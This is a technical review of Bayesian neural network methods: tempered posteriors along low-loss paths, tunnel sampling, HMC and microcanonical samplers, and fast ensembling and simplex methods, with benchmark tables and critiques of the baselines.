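In the curve plane, Izmailov and colleagues set the temperature T to 10,000. Three networks with equal prior density and total training log-likelihoods of −1000, −1010 and −1050 illustrate why T needs to be so large. Each network's weight is proportional to exp(log-likelihood/T).

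| T | Log-likelihood −1000 | Log-likelihood −1010 | Log-likelihood −1050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 10⁻²⁰% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39.8% | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| 10,000 | 33.4% | 33.4% | 33.2% |

At T = 1, the average is effectively the prediction of one network, even though all three networks fit the data almost equally well. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so their average losses per image would be 0.0200, 0.0202 and 0.0210. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of all 50,000 labels, so negligible differences per image become enormous differences in weight.

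For N training examples, a network whose average loss is higher by Δ has its weight multiplied by

exp(−NΔ/T)

With N = 50,000 and T = 10,000, this is exp(−5Δ), as if the training set contained only five images. A network with an average loss 0.02 higher than the best network's has 90% of its weight, and one with a loss 0.5 higher has 8%. A network on a high barrier, with a loss 5 higher, has about one part in 10¹¹. The tempered posterior is therefore nearly uniform along a good path but gives almost no weight to the barrier. It also gives non-negligible weight to some networks off the path that are noticeably worse than the endpoints.

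An infinite T would remove this protection, because the samples would then come from the prior, which is densest around the middle of the straight line. The best T in a plane must be large enough to include several networks in the average and small enough to exclude bad ones.

Izmailov and colleagues chose T = 10,000 by cross-validation with a different network, VGG-16, on the same data set. They tested the effect of T only in a five-dimensional trajectory subspace, where values between 1,000 and 10,000 worked well and T affected NLL more than accuracy. Sampling near T = 1 did no better than ordinary training, and very large values made the predictions too uncertain. The best value in the trajectory subspace may not be the best in the curve plane, because the curve plane's prior has a different centre.

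### Too few parameters, or the same data twice?

Izmailov and colleagues justify tempering by comparing the number of parameters with the number of training examples. The full network has far more weights than examples, but the subspace model has only two to ten parameters fitted to the same data. With so much data per parameter, the untempered posterior shrinks to a tiny region around the best-fitting point, and the predictions become overconfident.

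The shrinking would be correct if we believed the two-parameter model. The better objection to T = 1 is that nobody believes this model, because the plane leaves out millions of directions in which the weights are also uncertain. These directions affect how much posterior probability surrounds each network, since the probability of a region in the full weight space depends on its volume as well as its likelihood. Suppose the good region around the second network in the example is 0.001% wider than the region around the first in each of a million directions. Its volume is then larger by a factor of 1.00001^1,000,000 ≈ e¹⁰, which cancels the difference of 10 in log-likelihood but is not included when likelihoods are compared within the plane.

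This explains why the weights at T = 1 are unreliable, but it doesn't give the right value of T. It also doesn't show that nearly equal weights are correct, because the missing volumes could favour any of the three networks.

Dold and colleagues, in their 2026 study of fine-tuned language models, give a different reason. They average over M evenly spaced points t₁, …, t_M on a trained curve, with weights

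ϖⱼ(T) = p(D|tⱼ)^(1/T) / Σₖ p(D|tₖ)^(1/T)

As T goes to infinity, every weight approaches 1/M. They argue that weighting the curve's points by their likelihood on the training data counts that data twice, because the curve has already been fitted to it.

For example, suppose a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.13. Using this posterior as the prior and applying the same ten tosses again reduces the standard deviation to 0.10, even though there is no new data.

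Double counting is a valid objection to treating the weights at T = 1 as posterior probabilities. It applies to the curve plane too, because the plane's position depends on networks trained on the same data. But one network gets nearly all the weight mainly because the data set is large, not because of double counting. Training a path on half the data and weighting its points using the other half would avoid double counting. If the log-likelihoods in the example were also halved, to −500, −505 and −525, the best network would still receive 99.3% of the weight.

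The coin analogy is also imperfect. Training a curve lowers the average loss along it but does not distribute its points in proportion to their posterior probability. A uniform average over the curve is therefore not equivalent to a posterior average that counts the data exactly once.

Dold and colleagues compared uniform weights against T = 1 on five question-answering and language-reasoning data sets, using curves of different complexity that connected fine-tuned versions of the same language model. Uniform weights consistently gave better log-likelihood and accuracy on test data, and higher mutual information between the networks. With T = 1, performance matched that of a single model. When they tuned T on validation data, uniform weighting was again best.

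This is good evidence for uniform weights along a trained curve, but it does not favour double counting over the other explanations, because they all predict that T = 1 will do badly. The result also doesn't apply to a plane, where uniform weights would include the barrier. Dold and colleagues expect uniform weighting to be inadequate in more than one dimension, which would bring back the computation needed to evaluate the posterior.

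### Is a nearly uniform average still Bayesian?

Wilson and Izmailov defend tempering on the grounds that Bayesian inference should combine data with honest beliefs. If someone believes the model is wrong in some respects, a tempered posterior may represent their beliefs better than the ordinary posterior does. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) defends tempering more formally by showing that a tempered posterior is an ordinary posterior for a different likelihood and prior, both of which depend on T.

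Most of this debate concerns cold posteriors, with T below 1, which give the data more weight. Inference in the curve plane needs a very warm posterior instead. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest over the other 99 classes of CIFAR-100, raising these probabilities to the power 1/10,000 and rescaling them to add up to one gives every class a probability of about 1%. Read literally, the tempered likelihood implies that the training labels are almost pure noise. The final average, however, uses each network's original, confident predictions, and it is hard to find a single set of beliefs that justifies both steps.

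Bayesian neural networks do not seem to need such temperatures in general. In a 2021 study, Izmailov and colleagues used HMC to sample all the weights and obtained nearly optimal performance at T = 1. They concluded that the reported advantage of cold posteriors was largely a side effect of data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. The need for T = 10,000 therefore seems to come from restricting the weights to a plane.

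A more practical defence treats the temperature T as a setting to tune for prediction. *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023) argues that Bayesian inference does not readily guarantee good performance on new data, and that judging Bayesian models by that performance is reason enough to adjust T. This justifies choosing T by cross-validation, but it does not make the resulting weights a measure of how probable each network is.

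A uniform average is nevertheless the exact Bayesian model average at T = 1 when the prior is uniform along the path and the likelihood is the same everywhere on it. This follows from a step in the argument of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, where Bayes' rule leaves the prior unchanged. That step requires the likelihoods to be equal, but they need not be the highest possible.

The loss along real paths varies enough to concentrate nearly all the weight on the best points. With 50,000 examples, a variation of 0.001 in average loss changes the total log-likelihood by 50. The choice of prior is also somewhat arbitrary, because "uniform" depends on how one measures position on the path. As in path training, averaging over t gives a different result from averaging over length when the speed along the curve varies.

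## Sampling a tunnel around a path, compared with sampling the full posterior

In the curve plane, a sampler has to find a thin strip of good networks among many poor ones. The search gets harder with more flexible paths, because a Bézier curve with K + 1 control points generally spans K dimensions. Suppose a straight path of length 10 runs through a box with sides of length 10, and the good networks lie within a distance of 1 of the path. They fill 20% of the box in two dimensions and about 3% in three. In 20 dimensions, they fill less than one part in 10²⁰.

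In their 2025 study, Dold and colleagues therefore replaced the flat coordinates with ones that follow the path. They call the result a tunnel. A position in the tunnel consists of the path position t and K − 1 sideways distances ξ₁, …, ξ_{K−1}, and the network there has weights

w = b(t) + Σₖ ξₖ κₖ(t)

Here b(t) is a point on the path, and the κₖ(t) are unit vectors perpendicular to the path and to one another. If every ξₖ is zero, the network lies on the path.

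### Directions that turn with the path

The sideways directions have to change smoothly with t, or a sampler moving along the tunnel will suddenly jump. The textbook choice, the Frenet–Serret frame, derives them from the successive derivatives of the curve. Its main sideways direction points to the inside of the bend, which switches sides halfway along an S-shaped path. The direction flips there, and a network at ξ = 1 jumps to the other side of the path. The frame also needs a higher derivative for each added dimension and doesn't exist where one of these derivatives is zero.

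Dold and colleagues instead use a rotation-minimising frame, which turns only as much as the path forces it to:

1. Compute the Frenet–Serret directions at t = 0 and store them.
2. At a later t, compute the direction of the path and subtract from each stored direction the part that points along it.
3. Adjust the results so that they are at right angles to one another and have length one.
4. When the path has turned more than 45° since the last stored directions, store the current ones and continue from there.

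### Priors in t and in arc length

In the tunnel prior, t is uniform between 0 and 1 and each ξₖ is Gaussian, centred on zero. This prior therefore gives more weight to networks near the path, unlike the prior in the curve plane.

But a uniform t doesn't spread the prior evenly along the path. In a plane, the prior density at a point is

p(ξ) / [‖b′(t)‖ (1 − ξ/R)]

where R is the radius of the bend and ξ is positive towards its inside. The density is lower where the curve moves faster, because the same probability covers a longer stretch. It is higher inside a bend, where the sideways lines converge.

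For a quadratic curve whose endpoints are 50 apart and whose bend point is 20 from their midpoint, the speed ‖b′(t)‖ is 64 at the ends and 50 in the middle, so the prior is 28% denser in the middle than at the ends. The radius of curvature in the middle is about 31. Ignoring the effect of the Gaussian, the density there at a distance of 5 inside the bend is 19% higher than on the path, and at the same distance outside it is 14% lower.

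Drawing the arc length s uniformly instead of t removes the effect of speed. Correcting for bends as well requires a determinant that takes more computation as K grows, so Dold and colleagues correct only for speed. The remaining error is small if the tunnel is narrow compared with the radius of the bends.

### What the tunnel coordinates change

Dold and colleagues sampled the same trained paths in tunnel coordinates and in flat ones, using small networks and artificial data. The predictions were about equally good. Tunnel coordinates mainly made sampling more efficient, as measured by the effective sample size, which is the number of independent draws that would give as much information as a chain of correlated samples. In flat coordinates, this number fell as they added dimensions.

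The tunnel also gave better predictions at high posterior temperatures. This makes sense because samples at high temperatures lie close to the prior, which in a tunnel favours good networks. The best temperature was lower for tunnels with more dimensions. Dold and colleagues attribute this to the smaller gap between the number of dimensions they sample and the number of weights. Another likely reason is that the typical sideways distance of prior samples from the path grows with √(K − 1), so it is more than four times as large for K = 20 as for K = 2. The likelihood then needs more weight, which a lower temperature gives it, to keep samples near good networks.

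On MNIST, adding dimensions raised the log-likelihood but did not reliably improve accuracy. The tunnel had a better log-likelihood than the Laplace approximation, but not better accuracy.

### Results on five regression data sets

The main benchmark uses five small data sets from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and networks with three hidden layers of 16 ReLU units. The reference method, from *Connecting the Dots* by Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), samples all the weights using the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of HMC that sets the length of each move automatically. The table gives the log-likelihood on test data, averaged over five splits of the data. For numerical targets, this score can be positive because it uses a probability density, which can exceed one.

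| Data set | MCMC | Tunnel, K = 20 | Tunnel, K = 2 | Curve plane | Deep ensemble | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −1.09 | −3.05 |
| Bikesharing | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.94 | −2.83 |
| Concrete | 0.09 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.29 | −0.94 | −2.99 |
| Energy | 2.18 | 1.70 | 1.74 | 1.59 | −0.91 | −2.90 |
| Yacht | 2.90 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 | −0.91 | −2.91 |

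MCMC had the best score on every data set. On four of the five, the 20-dimensional tunnel scored closer to MCMC than the curve plane did, reducing the gap by between a fifth and two thirds. On yacht, the smallest data set, the 20-dimensional tunnel tied with the curve plane, and the two-dimensional tunnel did worse. The yacht scores also varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 3.01 for the two-dimensional tunnel.

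The tunnel outperformed the curve plane, but the two methods differed in more than their coordinates. The tunnel paths were trained with free endpoints and the curve-plane paths with fixed ones, and the samplers were also different. Changing only the coordinates hardly affected predictions on the artificial data, so the free endpoints are a more likely cause of the tunnel's advantage than the coordinates.

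### The noise level of the ensemble baseline

The deep ensemble's scores are suspiciously similar. Its typical prediction error ranges from 0.07 on energy to 0.31 on concrete, yet four of the five scores lie between −0.94 and −0.91. To score a numerical prediction, one needs a noise level σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian around the predicted value. If the root mean squared error is r, the average log-likelihood of a single Gaussian prediction is

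−½ ln(2πσ²) − r²/(2σ²)

With σ = 1, this is −0.919 for perfect predictions and only slightly lower for the ensemble's actual errors. The data have a standard deviation of one after rescaling, so setting σ = 1 treats all the variation in the target as noise.

Dold and colleagues say they trained ten networks from different starting weights and averaged their predictions, but they do not state the noise level, σ. It was probably close to one, though not exactly one throughout, because two of the scores are slightly above −0.919, the maximum possible when σ is one. A σ that was much too small could also produce low scores, but they would vary far more between data sets and between splits.

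These scores are low compared with that of plain linear regression, which scored −0.13 on energy with an error of 0.27 in the 2024 study by Sommer and colleagues. The ensemble in the tunnel benchmark scored −0.91 with an error of only 0.07.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the ensemble's score with a sensible noise level. The score is highest when σ equals r, where it is −1.419 − ln r. This estimate slightly favours the ensemble because σ is chosen using the test errors.

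| Data set | Ensemble error | Reported score | Estimated score with σ = r | Tunnel, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.30 | −1.09 | −0.21 | 0.34 |
| Bikesharing | 0.26 | −0.94 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| Concrete | 0.31 | −0.94 | −0.25 | −0.04 |
| Energy | 0.07 | −0.91 | 1.24 | 1.70 |
| Yacht | 0.13 | −0.91 | 0.62 | 1.33 |

The correction removes more than half of the tunnel's lead on every data set. On concrete, it puts the ensemble slightly ahead of the curve plane. Most of the remaining lead comes from the tunnel's smaller prediction errors, for example 0.18 against 0.30 on airfoil. Those errors don't depend on σ, so they are better evidence for the tunnel than the log-likelihoods. But the ensemble may also have been poorly trained. In the 2024 study, an ensemble of networks with two hidden layers had an error of 0.03 on yacht, compared with 0.13 here.

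The Laplace baseline has a similar problem. Its scores near −2.9 imply a σ of about 7, although its errors are close to the ensemble's. A model that ignored the inputs and always predicted the average with σ = 1 would score −1.42. The benchmark can therefore be used to compare the tunnel, the curve plane and MCMC, but it provides little evidence of how much better a tunnel estimates uncertainty than a well-tuned ensemble does.

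### How well does full sampling work?

The MCMC column is itself an approximation, because a sampler can miss parts of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues checked their long HMC runs of 2021 with a statistic called R̂, which compares the variation among all samples from several chains with the variation within each chain. R̂ is close to 1 if every chain covers the same range and larger if the chains are stuck in different places. It was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. They concluded from this that one long run captures most of the variety in predictions. However, R̂ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains did not all cover the same regions of weight space.

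They also plotted the posterior on a flat plane through three samples from one chain. The samples seemed to lie in three isolated modes, although the chain had moved from one to the next. Regions that look separate in a flat slice can thus be connected through other dimensions. A sampler confined to a curve plane cannot use those connections, and a 20-dimensional tunnel adds only a few more dimensions.

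*Connecting the Dots* examines whether connected modes make sampling feasible. Sommer and colleagues ran up to 12 chains on small fully connected networks. For one seven-layer network, they plotted pairs of weights from ten chains. In the first layer, each chain stayed in its own cluster. The clusters spread out and overlapped in the middle layers, then tightened again in the last layer. Sommer and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers have less freedom because they connect directly to the inputs and outputs, while units in the middle layers can swap roles.

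If this is right, a sampler needs to start in only a few distinct regions, even though a small network can have more than 10²⁰⁰ equivalent modes. The results with 12 chains fit this view. Predictions improved with more chains and more samples, and intervals that had been too narrow came close to containing the intended share of the true values. However, the plots are weak evidence that the modes are connected, because regions that are separate in thousands of dimensions can easily overlap when plotted in two.

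The results of the two studies differ on whether one chain is enough. Sommer and colleagues found that predictions varied considerably between chains, even when the combined model was well calibrated. The difference between the studies may come from the length of the moves, since each HMC sample on CIFAR-10 took about 70,000 steps, whereas NUTS usually stops at 1,024. The small networks also have less spare capacity, which tends to raise the barriers between modes.

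Full sampling with HMC improved predictions in the 2021 study. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, HMC labelled 89.6% of test images correctly, compared with 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 networks and 83.4% for a single network. On five UCI data sets, it usually matched or beat both SWAG and the earlier method of sampling a small subspace.

The ensemble matched HMC's predicted labels almost as often as one HMC run matched the other two. But it was more confident than HMC and better calibrated, since HMC's confidence tended to be lower than its accuracy. A method can therefore be well calibrated without closely matching the posterior. Individual HMC samples were often extremely confident. For some images, the probability of the true label switched between near one and near zero along the chain, and only the average was intermediate.

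Shorter runs can perform poorly on deeper networks. When Sheinkman and Wade deepened their small ReLU networks from one hidden layer to six, NUTS took more than 15 times as long and its predictions got worse.

### Starting samplers from trained networks

A sampler that starts from random weights may never reach a good region. In ReLU networks, many units can be switched off at the start. The sampler is then in a region with practically no posterior probability, and every move it proposes leads somewhere equally improbable. Sommer and colleagues call this a dying sampler. They report that in networks with three layers of 32 ReLU units, none of the chains beat linear regression on two of their data sets. With tanh units, whose outputs are bounded, about a third of the chains did.

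One solution is to train an ensemble in the ordinary way and start one chain from each member. A warm-up of 100 steps was then enough, compared with 10,000 from a random start. On the airfoil data set, the log-likelihood rose from 0.19 for the ensemble to 0.50 with ten samples and 0.58 with 1,000. Ten samples were enough to beat the ensemble on five of six data sets.

NUTS still needed far more computation than training did. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) replaced it in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* with a sampler that moves at constant speed. With d weights w and a direction u of length one, its motion follows

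dw = u dt

du = (I − uuᵀ) [∇ log p(w|D) dt/(d − 1) + η dB]

The gradient turns the sampler towards more probable weights, and the random noise dB, scaled by η, gradually randomizes its direction. The matrix I − uuᵀ removes the part of the change that points along u, so the direction changes but the speed stays constant.

Standard HMC checks each move and rejects some of them, which corrects the errors from taking finite steps. In high dimensions, this check forces the sampler to take very small steps. The new method omits the check. This introduces a small bias, which the method limits by adjusting the step size. Each chain takes 60,000 steps with two gradient calculations per step, or 120,000 calculations in total, while NUTS can need about 1.1 million.

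The next table gives the test log-likelihood and running time for networks with two hidden layers of 16 units. The sampling times exclude the time spent training the ensemble.

| Data set | Ensemble | NUTS | Microcanonical | Ensemble training (min) | NUTS sampling (min) | Microcanonical sampling (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bikesharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
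| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
| Yacht | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The new sampler matched or beat NUTS on every data set and was eight to nine times faster on the two largest. Its lead over the ensemble in this table is probably inflated, because the 2024 study reported better ensemble scores for networks of the same size (1.93 on energy and 2.55 on yacht). Sampling still beats those scores. These models predict a separate noise level for each input, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the tunnel benchmark. On airfoil, the ensemble had almost the same error as the one in the tunnel benchmark (0.31 against 0.30) but scored 0.02 instead of −1.09.

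The gains were smaller on larger networks. For an image classifier with 61,706 weights, trained on pictures of clothing, sampling raised the log-likelihood from the ensemble's −0.227 to −0.216. A single chain started from one trained network scored −0.225, about the same as the ensemble, so the region around one solution contained useful variety. With a smaller classifier on the same pictures, a single chain did much worse than the ensemble, scoring −0.684 against −0.486.

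An ensemble with twice as many members would be a fairer comparison than the original ensemble, because it would take roughly as long to train as this method takes in total. It would also predict much faster, because the sampler keeps 100 or 1,000 networks per chain.

These results weaken the case for tunnels on small networks. Restricting the weights to a tunnel reduces the number of dimensions, but each step still requires running the full network on the training data. Dold and colleagues took about 100,000 steps per chain, more than the microcanonical method needs to sample all the weights. The tunnel does save storage. With K = 20, it requires storing 21 sets of weights, plus 20 numbers for each sample.

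Both approaches require a lot of computation on large data sets if every step uses all the training examples. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) develops versions of the microcanonical sampler that use small batches.

### Do ensemble-started chains weight the modes correctly?

If the chains stay near their starting points and have equal weight, the number of samples in each mode depends on where training ended rather than on the mode's posterior probability. Plain deep ensembles have the same flaw. Sampling corrects the distribution within each mode but not the relative weights of the modes.

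*Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) uses Laplace approximations to propose samples from a posterior with several modes. One of its methods is importance sampling, which weights each proposed sample by the ratio of its posterior density to its proposal density. The weights can correct how much each mode contributes, but only if the proposals cover all the modes. The neural network in the experiments has two hidden units and seven weights, so the results don't show that the approach works for networks of practical size.

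### Using the shape of the posterior

Other recent methods use information about the local shape of the posterior to sample faster. Suppose the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01 in one direction and 1 in another. The sampler has to take steps of about 0.01 to avoid overshooting in the narrow direction, so it needs at least 100 steps to cover one standard deviation in the wide one. Rescaling the two directions removes the problem, but it requires knowing their widths.

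Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* that training already collects this kind of information. AdamW, a common training algorithm, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Large squared gradients tend to indicate steep, narrow directions. Schlager and colleagues use such statistics to set the sampler's scale in each layer, so the sampler can start without a warm-up. They tested scales based on the last gradient, the average gradient and the average squared gradient, as well as scales learned during a warm-up. The table shows log-likelihood for the first three data sets, where higher is better, and perplexity for the Shakespeare text, where lower is better.

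| Method | Protein | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.717 | −0.305 | −0.232 | 4.37 |
| Sampling, no rescaling | −0.643 | −0.264 | −0.222 | 4.26 |
| Sampling, last gradient | −0.617 | −0.258 | −0.210 | 4.28 |
| Sampling, squared gradients | −0.600 | −0.262 | −0.221 | 4.29 |
| Sampling, scales learned in warm-up | −0.691 | −0.294 | −0.220 | 4.34 |

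Every sampler beat the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, nearly all of the improvement came from sampling itself, and rescaling added little. On the Shakespeare text, rescaling made the results slightly worse. Rescaling more clearly helped when the step size was poorly chosen, because the sampler without it did much worse in that case. Learning the scales during a warm-up made them similar across chains, and Schlager and colleagues suspect that this reduced the ensemble's diversity.

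*Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) describes a method that is closer to path finding. It makes many copies of one trained network and gives each a fixed random direction. Each copy repeatedly takes a small step in its direction, then a few steps of gradient descent to bring the loss back down. This produces low-loss paths that spread out from one solution, without a second trained network. Because each copy keeps its direction, it tends to move steadily away instead of wandering back.

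Reichlin and colleagues then train an autoencoder on the collected weights, with an encoder that compresses them and a decoder that reconstructs them. The training encourages each path to become a straight line in the compressed space. To generate a new network, they choose one of the lines at random, pick a uniformly random point on it, and convert that point into weights with a single pass through the decoder. No further sampling steps are needed.

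They report better calibration than Gaussian approximations around one solution, and computation that grows slowly with network depth. But the procedure for collecting networks does not sample from the posterior, because gradient descent moves every copy towards lower loss and no step makes the number of copies in a region match its posterior probability. The equal weights along each line are a choice, as they are for a uniform average along a low-loss path.

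## Fast ensembles and low-loss volumes in image classification

Besides the computation it takes, averaging probabilities along a path can give overconfident networks too much influence. Garipov and colleagues found that, in their chain of 50 networks, those between the two ends and the bend were about as accurate as the rest but more confident, sometimes in wrong answers. Rescaling each network's confidence by an amount that depended on its loss cut the ensemble's test error from 21.03% to 20.7%, but this extra step needs manual tuning. Later methods use the low-loss regions around trained networks without first building and sampling a path.

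### Saving networks during one training run

Fast geometric ensembling starts from a single trained network. Garipov and colleagues reasoned that many low-loss paths must pass through this network, even if nobody has computed them. They had also seen predictions change after a short move along a path. They therefore expected to be able to collect networks for an ensemble by continuing training with steps large enough to leave the current solution but small enough to stay in the low-loss region.

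The method first trains a network in the usual way for about 80% of the normal time. After that, the learning rate repeatedly falls from a high value α₁ to a low value α₂ and rises again. If t is the position within a cycle, from 0 to 1, the learning rate is

α = (1 − 2t)α₁ + 2tα₂ for t ≤ 0.5

α = (2 − 2t)α₂ + (2t − 1)α₁ for t > 0.5

When the learning rate is high, the network moves quickly and its test error rises, but as the rate drops the network settles and the error falls. The algorithm saves the weights in the middle of each cycle, when the rate is lowest, then averages the predictions of the saved networks. For ResNet-164, the learning rate cycled between 0.05 and 0.0005 every four epochs. After 125 epochs of ordinary training, 22 epochs of cycling produced six networks, within the 150 epochs normally used to train one.

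Snapshot ensembling uses cycles of 20 to 40 epochs from the start of training. Its consecutive snapshots of a ResNet-164 were about 40 apart in weight space, compared with about 7 for fast geometric ensembling.

The shorter steps produce less varied networks than independent training. Two networks from the same run predicted different labels for 14.57% of the CIFAR-100 test images, compared with 19.97% for two independently trained networks. The normalised disagreement is 0.66 for networks from the same run and 0.93 for independent ones. Fast geometric ensembling compensates by producing more networks in the same training time.

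The table compares test errors at equal training time. One budget is the time it takes to train a single network. With three budgets, each method runs three times from new random weights and pools the networks from all three runs.

| Network and data | One network, one budget | Fast geometric, one budget | Independent networks, three budgets | Snapshots, three budgets | Fast geometric, three budgets |
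|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 27.4% | 25.7% | 24.45% | 24.69% | 23.54% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 21.5% | 20.2% | 18.59% | 18.91% | 18.21% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 19.2% | 17.7% | 17.01% | 16.97% | 16.88% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.75% | 6.48% | 5.90% | 5.95% | 5.66% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 4.72% | 4.54% | 3.77% | 4.30% | 3.98% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.82% | 3.65% | 3.31% | 3.55% | 3.52% |

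With one training budget, fast geometric ensembling always beat the single network. With three, it beat independent networks on CIFAR-100 but lost to them on CIFAR-10 with both residual networks. Garipov and colleagues suggest that ensembling matters more on CIFAR-100 because it has ten times as many classes and the same number of training images, which lets networks disagree more. The three-budget results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Fast geometric ensembling also takes longer to make predictions. With ResNet-164, it runs 18 networks, while the independent ensemble runs three.

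All of these figures are error rates, which don't measure calibration. The best evidence on uncertainty is the comparison by Ashukha and colleagues, in which ten networks from fast geometric ensembling had about the same calibrated log-likelihood as three independently trained networks.

Fast geometric ensembling also works on a pretrained network. Training a ResNet-50 with an ImageNet error of 23.87% for five more epochs produced an ensemble of four networks, including the original, with an error of 23.31%.

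Garipov and colleagues then joined the saved networks with straight lines. The loss stayed low along the whole chain, and the points between two saved networks had lower training loss and test error than the networks themselves. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses this effect.

### Gaussians around several modes

MultiSWAG, which Wilson and Izmailov proposed in 2020, trains K networks from different random weights, fits a SWAG Gaussian with mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ around each, and approximates the posterior by their mixture:

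q(w) = (1/K) Σₖ N(w; μₖ, Σₖ)

Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 networks from each Gaussian, so with five modes each prediction averages over 100 networks. Training takes no longer than for a deep ensemble of five, but prediction takes 20 times as long. For cases where that is too slow, they proposed MultiSWA, which uses only the mean of each Gaussian and therefore runs as fast as a deep ensemble.

MultiSWA and MultiSWAG both had a lower NLL than deep ensembles on corrupted CIFAR-10 images when the number of modes was small. MultiSWA draws no samples around its modes, so some of MultiSWAG's advantage over deep ensembles probably comes from better centres. On mildly corrupted images, MultiSWAG helped most with only a few independently trained networks. This agrees with the 2025 results of Jordahn and colleagues, who found that on ordinary test data, adding a Gaussian improved a single network but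 not an ensemble of ten or more.

Holodnak and Wollaber (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, tested directly whether exploring around each mode helps. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 (VGG13, ResNet20 and DenseNet40) and built ensembles with 1 to 16 modes, repeating each experiment five times. The modes came either from separate random starts or from successive cycles of one long run. They compared five ways to represent each mode:

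- Plain: use the trained network.
- Refined: train for up to ten more epochs at a small constant learning rate, and use the final network.
- Trajectory: do the same, but use the networks from all ten epochs.
- Last-layer variational inference: keep the other layers fixed and draw ten versions of the last layer from a fitted distribution.
- Last-layer MCMC: draw the ten versions with NUTS, using at most 1,500 training images, weighted to stand in for all 40,000.

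Adding modes improved the Brier score in every case, but exploring around them improved it little or not at all. The two last-layer methods generally scored about the same as the plain networks, except that MCMC was better for ResNet20 with separate starts and worse for VGG13 with successive cycles. The trajectory and refined ensembles had almost identical scores, although the trajectory ensemble contained ten times as many networks. Both clearly beat the plain ensemble for ResNet20 and DenseNet40 with separate starts, so the benefit came from the extra training rather than from averaging several networks per mode.

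In some cases, ECE was lowest with about three modes and rose as more were added, even though accuracy kept improving. This is expected if averaging eventually makes the predictions underconfident.

Holodnak and Wollaber leave open whether exploring a mode can help. They blame their simple techniques for producing too little variety, and suggest trying a larger learning rate. Their constant rate was 0.0001, whereas the rate in fast geometric ensembling rises to 0.05 for residual networks, so their saved networks probably moved very little. They also did not test the SWAG Gaussian. The last-layer methods are limited instead by using the same features from the earlier layers for every sample.

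### Growing a simplex around each network

A simplex can cover a larger region than these small moves. Line segments, triangles and tetrahedra are simplexes with two, three and four vertices. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021), each vertex is a complete set of network weights, and averaging the vertices in any proportions gives another network in the simplex.

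The algorithm builds the simplex one vertex at a time:

1. Train a network in the usual way and make it the first vertex.
2. Place a new vertex at the average of the existing ones.
3. Draw five random networks φ₁, …, φ₅ from the simplex and compute their average loss on a batch of training data.
4. Move only the new vertex, so as to reduce this average loss while increasing the simplex's volume V.
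5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 20 on CIFAR-100, then fix the vertex and add the next one.

The quantity that step 4 minimises is

(1/5) Σₕ L(φₕ) − λ log V

Without the second term, the new vertex could stay among the old ones, and the simplex would have no volume. The volume is proportional to the new vertex's height h above the face formed by the old vertices, so the term pushes the new vertex away from that face with strength λ/h. This push is very large when the simplex is nearly flat and weakens as the simplex grows.

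Benton and colleagues set λ to roughly 10⁻⁸ or less, so at a height of 1 the push is negligible. They found that changing λ hardly affected accuracy. The term thus prevents a complete collapse but probably doesn't determine how large the simplex becomes. Training noise may do more to spread the vertices, as it does for the control points of a free Bézier curve.

To draw a random network from a simplex, one draws a number from an exponential distribution for each vertex and divides each number by the total to get the proportions. This spreads the networks evenly over the simplex, because converting proportions to weights stretches every part of it equally. There is therefore no need to choose between sampling evenly by position and by arc length, as there is on a curve.

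Benton and colleagues first used simplexes to connect independently trained networks. They joined two VGG-16 networks through a growing set of shared vertices and checked 25 random networks from each shape. All the sampled networks had a training accuracy above 98%. The volume collapsed when they added an eleventh shared vertex, so they concluded that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. This criterion is rough because volumes in different numbers of dimensions have different units.

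Averaging networks drawn from these connecting volumes improved only modestly on the baselines, and the volumes that joined the fewest networks through the fewest extra vertices generally did best. Benton and colleagues therefore recommend growing a separate simplex around each independently trained network and averaging over all the simplexes, which need not be connected to one another. The success of this version is evidence for exploring the region around each mode, but not for averaging over the region between modes.

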